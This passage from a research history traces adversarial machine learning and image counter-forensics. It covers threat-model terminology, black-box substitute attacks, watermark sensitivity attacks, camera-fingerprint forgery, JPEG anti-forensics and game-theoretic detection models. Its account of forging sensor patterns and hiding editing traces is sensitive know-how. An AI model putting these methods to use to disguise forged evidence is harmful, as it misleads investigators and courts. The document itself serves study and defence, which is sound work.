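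Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, instead kept L0 small. They calculated how each pixel affects the network's score for every digit, then changed the pixels that most increased the target digit's score while lowering the other digits' scores. The network classified the altered MNIST images as the target digit 97.10% of the time, after changes to an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784.

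The choice of norm affects which attacks count as small. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an L∞ of 0.25 and an L2 of 7. Changing 32 pixels from black to white gives an L∞ of 1 but an L2 of only about 5.7. A guarantee of robustness up to an L∞ of 0.25 therefore doesn't cover the second attack, even though that attack changes fewer pixels and has a smaller L2.

### Attack surface, capability and goal

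Papernot and colleagues' 2015 paper also classified attackers, but only those who act after training. In 2016, *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, extended the classification to attackers who interfere with training. It built on the Berkeley taxonomy and organised its threat model around the attack surface and the attacker's capabilities and goals.

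A system's attack surface is every place where an attacker can interfere with it. Papernot and colleagues considered the whole path that data take through the system, not just the learning algorithm. In a self-driving car, a camera photographs a road sign, software processes the image, a model labels it, and the car brakes or drives on. An attacker could put stickers on the sign, alter the digital image, corrupt the model or tamper with its output. An attacker who can reach only the sign needs a change that survives photography and processing. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had shown that this was possible. They printed adversarial examples and photographed the printouts, and a network still misclassified the photographs.

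Capabilities cover both what the attacker can do and what the attacker knows. During training, an attacker might read the data, insert examples, alter existing ones, or change the learning algorithm, which Papernot and colleagues call logic corruption. After training, attackers differ mainly in how much they know about the model.

Papernot and colleagues described attackers' goals using computer security's traditional categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and added privacy. Confidentiality includes the secrecy of the model itself, which may be valuable property. They also distinguished integrity from availability differently than the Berkeley group, which had separated the two mostly by the type of error. Under its definitions, an attack that makes a spam filter block a competitor's bid violates availability. Papernot and colleagues defined an integrity attack as one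 that produces outputs of the attacker's choosing, which fits the blocked bid better than their definition of availability does.

Other papers adopted this threat model, including *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022). However, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review, found that most publications on such attacks neglected the threat model.

### White-box and black-box

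Papernot and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has some information about the model or its original training data, and black-box if the attacker knows nothing about the model. Biggio and Roli call an attack white-box only if the attacker knows everything, and gray-box if the attacker has partial knowledge. An attack by someone who knows a network's design but not its parameters is therefore white-box by Papernot and colleagues' definition but gray-box by Biggio and Roli's.

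Definitions of "black-box" vary too. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2021), by Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, uses the term for attackers who see only the label the model chooses, and calls an attack gray-box if the attacker also sees the model's confidence scores. Xu and colleagues' attack on the PDF detector Hidost is gray-box by this rule, but Papernot and colleagues list it as black-box. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) also requires that the attacker not know how the model was trained or on what data. Readers comparing two black-box results therefore have to check what each attacker could see.

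### Attacking a hidden model through a substitute

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a model when they could see only the labels it assigned. They generated most of the training data for their surrogate model themselves and had the target label it, whereas Biggio and colleagues had needed a set of realistic files to train theirs.

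In one test, they drew ten examples of each digit on a laptop trackpad and had the target label all 100. They trained their own network, the substitute, on these labels. They then made a new image from each existing one by slightly changing every pixel in a direction given by the gradient of the substitute's score for the target's label. These images helped show where the target's labels change. The target labelled the new images, and the researchers retrained the substitute. After six rounds of doubling, they had 6,400 images. They then used the fast gradient sign method on the substitute and sent the results to the target.

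The target was a digit classifier that the online service MetaMind had trained for the researchers on MNIST, without revealing its design. The substitute classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, but the target misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it at ε = 0.3. When the researchers started with 150 MNIST test images instead of their own drawings, the misclassification rate rose to 84.24%. A substitute therefore doesn't have to be accurate, as long as its boundaries between classes resemble the target's. The attacker can use the finished substitute to alter any number of images, whereas Lowd and Meek's spammer used queries to alter a single advertisement.

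The same approach caused error rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, reduced the number of queries to 800 by extending only a random selection of images in later rounds. The researchers had created both hosted models through their own accounts, and the Google service was meant for training on a customer's own data, so the results do not show that the attack would have worked on Google's own image-recognition model.

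Papernot and colleagues described their attacker as having no knowledge of the model, but they acknowledged that the attacker must know roughly what the model takes as input and what it outputs, as Biggio and Roli also argue. In their attack, the attacker knew that the model classified handwritten digits.

### The older and newer terms

The table sets the Berkeley and Cagliari terms beside those of deep learning research. Few pairs match exactly.

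| Older term | Newer term | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory attack, evasion | Inference-time attack | "Adversarial example" names the altered input, not the attack |
| Causative attack, poisoning | Training-phase attack | Papernot and colleagues include changes to the learning algorithm |
| Perfect knowledge | White-box | Some authors also use "white-box" for partial knowledge |
| Limited knowledge | Gray-box | Some authors divide these cases between white-box and black-box |
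| Zero knowledge | Black-box | The attacker may see labels only, or scores as well |
| Surrogate | Substitute | None in most uses |
| Maximum change, d_max | Perturbation bound, ε | ε usually limits a norm, while d_max can limit any measure of change |
| Targeted or indiscriminate | No standard equivalent | Describes which inputs or victims the attacker cares about |
| Error-specific or error-generic | Targeted or untargeted | Describes which wrong label the attacker wants |
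| Privacy violation | Attack on confidentiality or privacy | The newer terms separate the secrecy of the model from that of the data |

### Two meanings of "targeted"

In the Berkeley taxonomy, a targeted attack aims at a particular input or victim, whereas in deep learning the term means an attack that aims at a particular wrong label. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) gives the example of a program that sorts malware into families. If a file belongs to family A, an untargeted attacker wants the program to assign it to any other family, while a targeted attacker wants it assigned to family B.

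The two distinctions are independent, as an attack on a road-sign classifier shows.

| | One chosen wrong label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen sign | Make the stop sign at a certain junction read as a yield sign | Make that stop sign read as anything else |
| Any sign | Make as many signs as possible read as yield signs | Cause as many errors as possible |

The Berkeley group would call both attacks in the top row targeted, while deep learning researchers would use the word for both in the left column. To avoid confusion, Biggio and Roli kept the older meaning of "targeted" and used "error-specific" for the newer one.

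In their 2015 paper, Papernot and colleagues also distinguish "targeted misclassification" from "source/target misclassification". In the first, the attacker may invent any input that gets the chosen label, even a meaningless pattern of speckles. In the second, the attacker must start with a given input, such as an image of a particular digit. Carlini and colleagues note that others call the second kind "targeted".

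### Smallest change or highest confidence

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces an error. The attacker described by Biggio and colleagues instead tries to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer while keeping the change within a fixed limit. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should involve minimal changes. They trace it to Szegedy and colleagues' original purpose, which was to study how sensitive networks are, not to test their security.

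Biggio and Roli argue that high-confidence attacks show how much accuracy a classifier can lose at each budget, while minimal-change attacks provide a guarantee only against an average amount of change. This is a fair objection to reporting only the average, but a tester who finds the true minimum change for every image can draw the same security evaluation curve by counting how many of these minimums fall within each budget.

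The argument for changing an input by more than the minimum is stronger when the attacker is unsure of the target. An example that barely crosses a surrogate model's decision boundary may not cross the target's. Szegedy and colleagues found that enlarging their changes fooled a separately trained network far more often. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner also used high-confidence examples to defeat several defences designed against minimal ones.

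Papernot and colleagues wanted the smallest change for a different reason, to keep people from noticing it. But not all deep learning researchers looked for the smallest change. The fast gradient sign method uses a fixed budget, as Biggio and colleagues' attack does.

### When did the field begin?

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues published their attack on spam filters. They complain that many papers imply it began in 2014 and that deep learning researchers kept rediscovering known results. Their examples include surrogate models and attacks that repeatedly follow the gradient while staying within a budget. They also think training on adversarial examples resembles Dalvi and colleagues' defence.

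By 2013, researchers had a taxonomy, working poisoning attacks, methods for attacking a classifier through queries, and their own workshops. Biggio and colleagues had also used gradients to alter MNIST digits. Neither Szegedy and colleagues nor Goodfellow and colleagues cited any of the earlier work on spam filters, intrusion detectors or malware.

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) instead begins with Szegedy and colleagues, crediting them with the first demonstration that small changes to images could fool deep networks. The best argument for this date is that their finding was unexpected. Few people would be surprised that changing the words can fool a filter that counts them. It was much more surprising that a barely visible change could make the best image-recognition networks mistake a picture of something else for an ostrich.

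Their discovery also attracted far more researchers. Biggio and Roli counted over 150 papers on the subject posted to the preprint server arXiv in two years. Carlini's (2018) reading list, last updated in November 2019, linked to a separate list of more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. That list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. The list is unfiltered and covers only adversarial examples, so it does not measure the growth of the whole field. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that research concentrated on images partly because images are easier to attack. Changing a pixel still leaves a valid picture, but changing a byte may stop a program from working.

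If the field is the study of attacks on learning systems, 2004 is the better starting date, though Kearns and Li's work on corrupted training data came even earlier. The later date fits research on adversarial examples in deep networks. Carlini's reading list begins with Biggio and colleagues' 2013 paper, so it reflects some of the older history.

Where a history of the field starts affects what it covers as well as whom it credits. A history that starts with Szegedy and colleagues leaves out the early work on poisoning. It can also leave out lessons about testing defences, such as Biggio and colleagues' finding that flat scores can make a network look robust. Researchers later proposed defences for deep networks that hid the gradient, including distillation. Attackers got around distillation by using the gradients of a substitute model, which the defence did not affect.

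## How multimedia forensics described its opponents, 1997 to 2012

Engineers who protect images, sound and video were studying attackers by the late 1990s, separately from machine learning researchers. The attackers' early targets included the digital watermark, a faint pattern that a publisher adds to a picture or recording, for example to show who owns it or whether anyone may copy it. People don't notice the pattern, but a detector programmed to look for it can find it.

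### Query attacks on watermark detectors

One proposed use of watermarks was copy protection for DVDs. The watermark would carry an instruction such as "never copy", and recorders that followed the scheme would refuse to copy the disc. Every such recorder had to contain a detector, so anyone who bought one could test as many altered copies as they liked. Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz described how to exploit this in 1997 and 1998 papers. *Some General Methods for Tampering with Watermarks*, Lin's set of lecture slides on the 1998 paper, describes an attacker who works out the detector's behaviour by experiment and then finds a pattern that cancels the watermark. Researchers call this a sensitivity attack.

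A simple detector multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by the matching value wᵢ of the secret pattern and adds up the results:

s = Σ wᵢxᵢ

A linear watermark detector multiplies each pixel's value by a weight wᵢ, adds the results to get s, and reports a watermark if s exceeds a threshold. Suppose that every wᵢ is +1 or −1. The attacker first degrades a marked picture until the detector only just finds the watermark, then brightens one pixel. If the detector no longer finds the watermark, that pixel's wᵢ is −1; otherwise it is +1. After testing every pixel this way, the attacker knows the whole pattern and can subtract it from the marked picture. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes about 262,000 queries, which is practical for a computer connected to a detector but not for a person working by hand. Lowd and Meek's later attack on linear spam filters exploits the same weakness of weighted sums.

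Linnartz and van Dijk (1998) used information theory in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images* to measure how much a watermark detector reveals to an attacker who queries it. Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit about the watermark, so a designer can ask how many answers an attacker needs and whether the detector could reveal less.

Watermark researchers also invited attacks. The Break Our Watermarking System contest gave participants three months, three watermarked images and online access to a detector whose design they did not know. In *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle*, Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007) describe how they defeated the watermark in the first phase while preserving the highest average image quality of any attack. The "oracle" in the title is the detector, which they could query without seeing how it worked.

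### Traces that nobody put there on purpose

Watermarking is part of information hiding, a field that also includes steganography, the hiding of secret messages in ordinary-looking files. In 2016, Böhme and Kirchner called media forensics the youngest subfield associated with information hiding. Forensic analysts have no watermark to look for, so they must rely on traces that cameras and software leave by accident.

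Resizing or rotating a picture leaves one such trace. The new pixels fall between the old ones, so the software calculates their values from their neighbours, a process called resampling. If it stretches a row of three pixels with the values 10, 20 and 40 to five pixels, the row becomes 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, and every second pixel is the average of the two beside it. Such a regular pattern is unlikely to come from the scene. Compression leaves traces too, because it rounds off some of the information in a picture. Analysts also use the sensor noise that links a picture to a particular camera.

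These traces are weak evidence against a forger who knows about them. Most early detectors reduced an image to a few measurements, often a single number. Böhme and Kirchner argue that an analyst's model of images is easier to defeat the more restricted it is, because a forger has to correct only the properties the model includes.

### The first attacks on image forensics

Kirchner and Böhme (2007), in *Tamper hiding*, showed how to resize and rotate pictures without leaving the periodic pattern. A fuller version of their method, published in 2008, splits the picture into fine detail and a smoother remainder. It resamples the fine detail at slightly random positions, which breaks up the regular intervals that produce the pattern. Random shifts make sharp edges look jagged, so the method uses an edge detector to make the shifts smaller there. It resamples the remainder normally and applies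 a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. It then adds the two parts together.

In tests on up to 200 images, the method greatly reduced the detection rate, but the detector still caught 10% to 20% of the altered pictures. Böhme and Kirchner also suspected that the method might leave new traces, and other researchers had already built detectors for median filtering.

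Thomas Gloe, Kirchner and colleagues forged a picture's origin in *Can We Trust Digital Image Forensics?*, also published in 2007. They made photographs from a Canon S70 appear to come from a Canon S45. For each camera, they averaged pictures taken in complete darkness to get D, the signal that the sensor produces without light. They also averaged pictures of an evenly lit surface to get F, each pixel's sensitivity to light. Apart from a factor that keeps the average brightness the same, the forged picture is

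J = (I − D₁) × F₂ / F₁ + D₂

where I is the original picture, 1 stands for the S70 and 2 for the S45. Subtracting D₁ and dividing by F₁ removes the first camera's pattern, and the other two steps insert the second camera's. A forger who only inserted the new pattern would leave both in the picture, and a thorough analyst might notice.

With 20 pictures of each kind, the S70's pattern almost disappeared. The forged pictures then matched the S45's pattern about as strongly as genuine S45 pictures did. The two groups' scores were still distributed slightly differently, but an analyst with only a few pictures would have struggled to tell the groups apart.

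This attack defeated an early detector that used simple correlation, but the forger needed access to the original camera. A forger without the second camera can estimate its pattern from published photographs. But an analyst who has the same photographs may expose the forgery by comparing it with them.

Forged traces can also be stronger than genuine ones. Most colour cameras record only one colour at each pixel and calculate the other two from neighbouring pixels, which creates a pattern of dependencies between pixels that editing tends to destroy. In 2005, a researcher restored this pattern by repeating the camera's calculation on the edited picture, and Kirchner and Böhme later found a less damaging way to do this. In a test on 1,000 images, their method fooled the detector every time. However, the restored pattern was often stronger than in genuine photographs, probably because real cameras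 process a picture further after calculating its colours. An analyst who knew this could treat an unusually strong pattern as suspicious.

### Forensics as a classification problem

The 2012 chapter by Böhme and Kirchner put these attacks into a formal framework. It treats every picture as the output of a function

I = generate(N, θ)

where N is the scene and θ covers everything about how the picture came about, such as the camera, its settings and any later editing. The function has two stages, called acquire and process. A picture is original if nothing happened to it in the second stage. The analyst is "passive" and "blind", meaning that they had no influence on either stage and know only what the picture itself reveals.

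Editing does not automatically make a picture a forgery. All original pictures of natural scenes count as authentic, and a processed version J of an authentic picture I stays authentic if the two are semantically equivalent:

|dist(I, N) − dist(J, N)| < d

Here dist measures how far a picture's meaning departs from the scene, and d is a tolerance. A smaller copy of a photograph would normally pass this test, but a copy with one person removed would probably fail. Böhme and Kirchner acknowledge that meaning depends on context and interpretation, but assume that someone can measure it. Their definition does not cover a forger who photographs a printout of an edited picture, since the new photograph is technically an original.

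The analyst then divides the possible ways of making a picture into classes. Detecting editing might require one class for original pictures and another for processed ones, while identifying a camera requires a class for each candidate. The analyst classifies processes rather than pictures because two processes can produce the same picture. An entirely black image, for example, could come from almost any camera. The analyst therefore has to work with P_C(I), the probability of seeing picture I if it came from class C.

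A forensic algorithm is a function, decide(I), that assigns each picture to a class. Many algorithms choose the class that is most probable given the picture. With two classes, this means calling the picture a forgery if

P₁(I) / P₀(I) > τ

where P₁ is the distribution of forgeries, P₀ that of authentic pictures, and τ a threshold. An algorithm can also decline to decide if the most probable class is not probable enough, or is too close to the second.

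### The definition of a counter-forensic attack

An algorithm is vulnerable, by this account, if for a given picture I there is some processing step, called attack, for which J = attack(I) and

decide(J) ≠ decide(I)

subject to two constraints. The semantic constraint requires I and J to be semantically equivalent. Without it, a forger could "defeat" the algorithm by replacing the picture with a genuine photograph of something else. The computational constraint requires that the forger have a non-negligible chance of finding the attack with a given amount of computation. Otherwise, an algorithm would count as vulnerable because of an alteration that nobody could ever find.

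Forgers usually want to change a picture's meaning, and the framework treats that change as a separate step from the counter-forensic attack. Someone who removes a person from a photograph first changes its meaning, which leaves traces, and then hides the traces. Only the second step is the attack, so it must not change the edited picture's meaning. Forging the camera's identity does not require the first step.

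This definition concerns a single algorithm. To judge an attack against every possible algorithm, Böhme and Kirchner compare the distribution P₀ of the pictures that the forger wants to imitate with the distribution P₁ of the pictures that the attack produces. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P₀, P₁) = Σ P₀(I) log [P₀(I) / P₁(I)]

where the sum covers all possible pictures. An attack is ε-reliable if the divergence is at most ε. If it is zero, the attack is perfectly reliable, because the two distributions are identical and no examination of the picture can help the analyst.

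For example, suppose an analyst can check only whether a trace is present, and the trace appears in 90% of authentic pictures and 10% of forgeries. The divergence is then about 2.5 bits. If an attack makes the trace appear in 80% of forgeries, the divergence ε falls to about 0.05 bits. An analyst who never accuses an authentic picture must then miss at least 2^(−ε) of the forgeries, or about 96%. If the attack instead put the trace in every forgery, the divergence would be infinite, because the absence of the trace would prove a picture authentic. The forger therefore has to reproduce the normal variation in a trace as well as the trace itself.

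Nobody can calculate this divergence for real photographs, because there are too many possible pictures to estimate either distribution. Researchers also have few examples of good forgeries, which take skilled manual work to make. Both sides therefore have to rely on simplified models of images. Böhme and Kirchner describe the contest as a competition for the best image model, in which an attack works only until forensic algorithms improve.

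### Three distinctions

Böhme and Kirchner also classify attacks in three ways. One is whether the attack exploits poor robustness or poor security. Robustness is how reliably an algorithm works under legitimate processing, such as compressing a picture for a website. Security is how well it detects illegitimate processing that someone has deliberately concealed. A forger can exploit poor robustness with little knowledge, by shrinking or heavily compressing a picture until the traces are gone. An attack on security, such as the camera forgery, requires knowing what the algorithm measures.

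Most authors at the time tested how their algorithms coped with compression. These tests measure average reliability. An algorithm must withstand ordinary compression to be secure, but one that does may still fail when someone deliberately tries to deceive it.

Which image processing counts as legitimate depends on the setting. A judge in a traffic case may accept compressed photographs that a driver e-mailed to an insurer. But if the driver says the files came straight from the camera without compression, traces of compression are evidence against that claim. Courts and editors can therefore make attacks on robustness harder by demanding better image quality.

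A second distinction is between post-processing attacks, which clean up a finished forgery, and integrated attacks, which replace the editing tool with one that does not leave the usual traces. Gang Cao and colleagues designed both kinds to hide contrast changes. Increasing the contrast moves brightness values apart and rounds them to whole numbers, so some values never occur and others occur too often. Both attacks hide this pattern by adding random noise. The integrated attack adds the noise before rounding, so the noise and the rounding errors partly cancel out. The post-processing attack adds it after rounding, which damages the picture slightly more.

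In yet another sense of "targeted", a targeted attack exploits the weaknesses of one particular forensic algorithm. A universal attack is meant to preserve so many statistical properties of the image that even algorithms unknown to the attacker will not detect the manipulation. Combining all the known targeted attacks does not generally produce a universal one, because they interfere with each other. In 2012 it was an open question whether anyone could build image models good enough for a universal attack against several algorithms at once.

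### Hiding JPEG compression, and finding it again

The longest exchange between attackers and analysts in this period concerned JPEG, the most common format for photographs. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 numbers called coefficients, which describe how much coarse and fine variation it contains. The software divides each coefficient y by a step size q, and stores the result as a whole number. To display the picture, it multiplies by q again:

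ŷ = q × round(y / q)

With a step of 10, coefficients of 27 and 34 both become 30. A histogram of the coefficients then has peaks at multiples of 10 and hardly anything in between, even if somebody later saves the picture in another format.

In *Identification of Bitmap Compression History* (2003), Fan and de Queiroz developed a way to detect whether an image had been compressed and to estimate the quantization step sizes. They designed it for image-processing software that receives a picture without its history and needs to know, for example, whether to remove compression artefacts, and they had no forger in mind.

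In 2010, Matthew Stamm, K. J. Ray Liu and two colleagues published an attack on this detector. In uncompressed photographs, the values of most coefficients roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off equally on both sides:

f(x) = (λ/2) exp(−λ|x|)

The attack estimates λ from the heights of the peaks in the compressed picture. It then adds random noise to spread each peak into the gaps in the proportions the curve predicts. With a step of 10, for instance, coefficients at 30 spread between 25 and 35, with more of them near 25. The coefficient for a block's average brightness does not follow the curve, so the attack spreads its values evenly.

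Stamm and colleagues tested 244 images and counted compression as detected if the detector estimated any step size above 1. After the attack, it detected compression in 4% of the images saved at JPEG quality 90, 7% at quality 70 and 18% at quality 50. Böhme and Kirchner pointed out that the paper did not report how often the detector flagged uncompressed images. If it also flagged 4% of those, it did no better than chance at separating them from the attacked images at quality 90, but if it flagged none, the attack had failed on 4% of the images at that quality. The paper also gave only one measurement of image quality.

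The same group used a median filter and more noise to hide a second trace, the faint edges between blocks. This method worked against a detector that used a single measure of those edges, unless the compression was extreme. Böhme and Kirchner were cautious about the result because a similar technique in steganography had worked only against the exact measure it was designed to beat.

Lai and Böhme (2011), in *Countering Counter-Forensics*, then found a flaw in the first attack. Compression often rounds every coefficient for the finest detail to zero. This leaves only one peak, which a larger λ always fits better, so the attack has no estimate of λ from which to generate its noise. Lai and Böhme built a detector that targets this case.

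Lai and Böhme then took the forger's role and improved the attack by filling in the missing estimates, which defeated their new detector. Their next detector caught the improved attack using calibration, a technique from steganalysis (the detection of hidden messages). Steganalysts crop a few pixels from a picture so that the old blocks no longer line up with the new ones, then recalculate the coefficients to estimate what the picture's statistics would be if nobody had tampered with it. Lai and Böhme supported each step with experiments on two sets of 800 greyscale images that had never been compressed or resampled.

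*Revealing the Traces of JPEG Compression Anti-Forensics* (2013) describes another method of detecting the original attack, and this method works whatever step sizes the compression used. But the designers of each of these defences, like Dalvi and colleagues with their spam filter, already knew the attack they were defending against.

### The name and the borrowed ideas

Stamm's group called its work "anti-forensics", a word that computer crime investigators already used for wiping or hiding evidence on a disk. Böhme and Kirchner treat the two terms as synonyms but prefer "counter-forensics", which they argue describes a practical reaction to forensics, while "anti-forensics" suggests disapproval of it. They had reasons not to disapprove, since attacks reveal how reliable forensic methods are, and removing the traces that identify a camera can protect a whistle-blower who sends photographs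 to a newspaper.

The word "attack" came from cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers. Böhme and Kirchner wrote that counter-forensics relates to forensics as cryptanalysis does to cryptography. The distinction between targeted and universal attacks came from steganalysis and watermarking. The divergence measure resembles one that Christian Cachin proposed for steganography in 1998, since people who hide messages also want their pictures to be statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. The principle that robustness is necessary but not sufficient for security came from watermarking.

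None of the chapter's 52 references is about adversarial machine learning, and the closest is a general textbook on pattern recognition. Yet Böhme and Kirchner recommended that analysts combine several measurements, and use machine learning if there were too many to handle otherwise. They found it "somewhat reassuring" that nobody had yet published a counter-forensic attack on image forensics based on machine learning. Dalvi and colleagues had published their attack on a learned spam filter eight years earlier.

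## Multimedia forensics takes over the terms of adversarial machine learning, 2012 to 2018

In December 2012, Mauro Barni, an engineer at the University of Siena, gave a keynote talk, *Adversary-aware signal processing* (Barni, 2012), at WIFS, an annual workshop on information forensics and security. He told his audience that a field called adversarial machine learning had existed since about 2004 and studied problems very similar to their own. He admitted that this had surprised him too. He recommended the Berkeley group's 2010 paper as an introduction, and said that Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters was famous but not well known to his audience.

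Barni complained that researchers in watermarking, forensics, spam filtering, biometrics and network security rarely talked to each other and kept reinventing the same solutions. Most of them faced a yes-or-no question, such as whether a particular camera took a picture or whether an e-mail is spam. In each case the attacker tries to move an input across the boundary between the two answers. In *Coping with the enemy*, Barni and Pérez-González (2013) made a first attempt at a common framework for forensics, watermarking and adversarial machine learning, and called the subject adversary-aware signal processing. Signal processing is the branch of engineering that deals with images, sound and other measured data.

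Forensic detectors were also moving away from the few hand-designed measurements that a forger could correct one by one. Some researchers were already training classifiers to detect double JPEG compression in 2008, and trained detectors later became much more elaborate. *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (Chen, Tondi and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that feeds 686 measurements of a picture into a support vector machine (SVM). Boato (2017) presented neural networks that learn a camera's traces from the pixels, without hand-designed features.

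A gradient search can work out how to adjust 686 measurements at once, which nobody can do by hand. Chen and colleagues' detector was an SVM with an RBF kernel, so they could attack it much as Biggio and colleagues had attacked malware detectors in 2013. An attacker could also train a surrogate of such a detector or corrupt its training data. Forensic researchers now needed the terms that adversarial machine learning already had for these attacks.

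### The source identification game

Barni started from game theory. His *A game theoretic approach to source identification with known statistics* (2012) set out a first version of the source identification game. He and Benedetta Tondi, also at Siena, developed it in *The Source Identification Game* (2013).

A source is anything that produces data with characteristic frequencies, such as a camera, or a camera followed by an editing program. Source X represents the normal case and source Y the abnormal one. The defender receives a sequence of n symbols, such as pixel values, and must decide whether it came from X. The attacker takes a sequence from Y and alters it so that the defender attributes it to X.

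The defender's probability of wrongly rejecting a sequence from X must be at most 2^(−λn), where λ is fixed in advance. The attacker may change the symbols by no more than L_max on average. The payoff is the false negative rate, the probability that the defender attributes an altered sequence from Y to X. The defender tries to minimize this rate and the attacker tries to maximize it, so the game is zero-sum.

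Barni and Tondi assume that the symbols are independent of one another and that the defender looks only at how often each symbol occurs. For a picture, this means the defender sees the histogram and nothing else. The defender's best strategy is then to accept a sequence with observed frequencies P if

D(P, P_X) < λ − m log(n + 1)/n

Here P_X is the distribution of source X, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Böhme and Kirchner also used, and m is the number of different symbols. The last term shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer. The attacker's best strategy is to bring the frequencies as close to P_X as the limit on changes allows.

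The defender's strategy is the best one whatever the attacker does, and it does not depend on Y. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter, by contrast, relied on knowledge of the spammer's budget and prices. But the defender can still lose with the best strategy. As sequences get longer, the false negative rate tends to either 0 or 1. Barni and Tondi call the set of sources for which it tends to 1 the indistinguishability region of X.

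Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, reduced the outcome to one number, which they call the security margin. It measures how much change the attacker needs as λ shrinks towards zero, which favours the defender. This margin equals the earth mover distance between the two distributions. If each distribution is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. The defender can tell the sources apart if the margin exceeds L_max, and not otherwise.

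For example, suppose pictures have four brightness levels, 0 to 3, and unedited pictures use each level for a quarter of their pixels. A crude contrast adjustment leaves half the pixels at 0 and half at 2. To hide it, the forger raises half the 0s to 1 and half the 2s to 3. Half of all pixels move by one level, so the security margin is 0.5. A forger who may change pixels by 0.5 levels on average can defeat every test that uses only the histogram. If the limit is lower, a histogram test can detect the adjustment if the picture is large enough.

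Barni also used the game to separate security from robustness. Suppose X produces 1s 90% of the time and Y produces them 50% of the time. An attacker who may change 40% of Y's symbols can turn 0s into 1s until the two sources match. Random noise that flips 40% of Y's symbols doesn't make them match, because it turns as many 1s into 0s as 0s into 1s. The test is therefore robust to this much noise but not secure against an attacker who makes the same number of changes. If the attacker can also alter the sequences from X, changing 20% of each is enough to bring both to 70%. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) analyses an attacker who can alter both.

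In practice, analysts have to estimate a camera's frequencies from sample pictures, so Barni and Tondi (2013) studied a game in which both players have only training data, either the same sample or separate ones. This limit helps the attacker, but in 2014 they proved that the security margin stays the same. In *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (2017), they also let the attacker replace part of the training data, and calculated the share of fake samples that makes reliable distinction impossible. Kearns and Li had asked much the same question about learning algorithms in 1988.

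The game provides little information about an analyst who looks beyond the histogram, for instance at relationships between neighbouring pixels. Barni pointed out in his keynote that such an analyst might make the best attack too hard to compute, perhaps with some loss of robustness.

### Guiding an investigation and defending evidence in court

In *Threat Models and Games for Adversarial Multimedia Forensics*, Barni and Tondi (2017) then wrote threat models specifically for forensics, describing the attacker's goals, information and possible actions. They distinguish an investigative scenario, in which forensic analysis helps investigators decide what to do next, from a use-in-court scenario, in which someone has to defend the evidence during a lawsuit. They argue that attackers' goals and actions differ greatly between the two scenarios, and they propose separate games for each.

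A forger who wants to mislead an investigation succeeds if nobody examines the picture closely. In court, the opposing side can have its own experts take the time to examine it, and a defendant may benefit just from casting doubt on a genuine picture. The Berkeley and Cagliari models don't make this distinction between investigations and court, since nobody has to defend a spam filter's decisions before a judge.

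Barni and Tondi also distinguish detectors built on a statistical model from detectors that use machine learning. Those that use machine learning need a suitable training set, which the attacker can also interfere with.

### Borrowed terms and new categories

In their 2018 overview, Barni, Tondi and Matthew Stamm, who had earlier worked on hiding JPEG compression, openly adopted the machine learning vocabulary. They took two terms from Huang and colleagues. The overview covers only "exploratory" attacks, because nearly all known counter-forensic methods act at test time, and it classes these attacks as "integrity" violations, because the forger wants the analyst to miss a manipulation. It takes the terms "perfect knowledge" and "limited knowledge" from Biggio and colleagues.

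They write the detector as

φ(L, X; D)

where X is the set of features and D is the training data. L covers everything else, including the type of algorithm, its parameters and, for a trained detector, the learning method. Biggio and Roli's list of what an attacker may know, (D, X, f, w), has the same contents, except that L combines the algorithm f and the learned parameters w. For a forensic test that an engineer designed by hand, D simply drops out. The notation therefore covers the older forensic tools, which had no training data for an attacker to know or corrupt.

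Barni and colleagues divide limited-knowledge attacks into three categories of their own.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | Everything about φ | Finds the closest picture that φ gets wrong | Gradient search against an SVM |
| Universal | Only the features X | Defeats every detector that uses those features | Restoring a natural histogram after a contrast change |
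| Surrogate-based | Part of L or D | Attacks a home-made imitation of φ | Copying a camera's noise pattern, estimated from its pictures |
| Laundering | Very little | Adds noise, compresses, resizes or filters the picture | Compressing a forgery again |

These categories give some older attacks new names. When Gloe, Kirchner and colleagues forged a camera's identity in 2007, they had to estimate the noise pattern that the analyst would look for. Barni and colleagues count this as a surrogate-based attack, although nobody trained a model.

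Barni and colleagues classify many other early attacks as laundering, including Kirchner and Böhme's method for hiding resizing and Stamm's for hiding JPEG compression. Other authors often called these attacks targeted, but Barni and colleagues object that the attacks make little use of what the forger knows about the detector, and that most authors used a particular detector only to show that their attack worked. The laundering label fits loosely, however. Stamm's method, for example, shapes its noise to follow a particular statistical curve, which takes more thought than resaving a picture.

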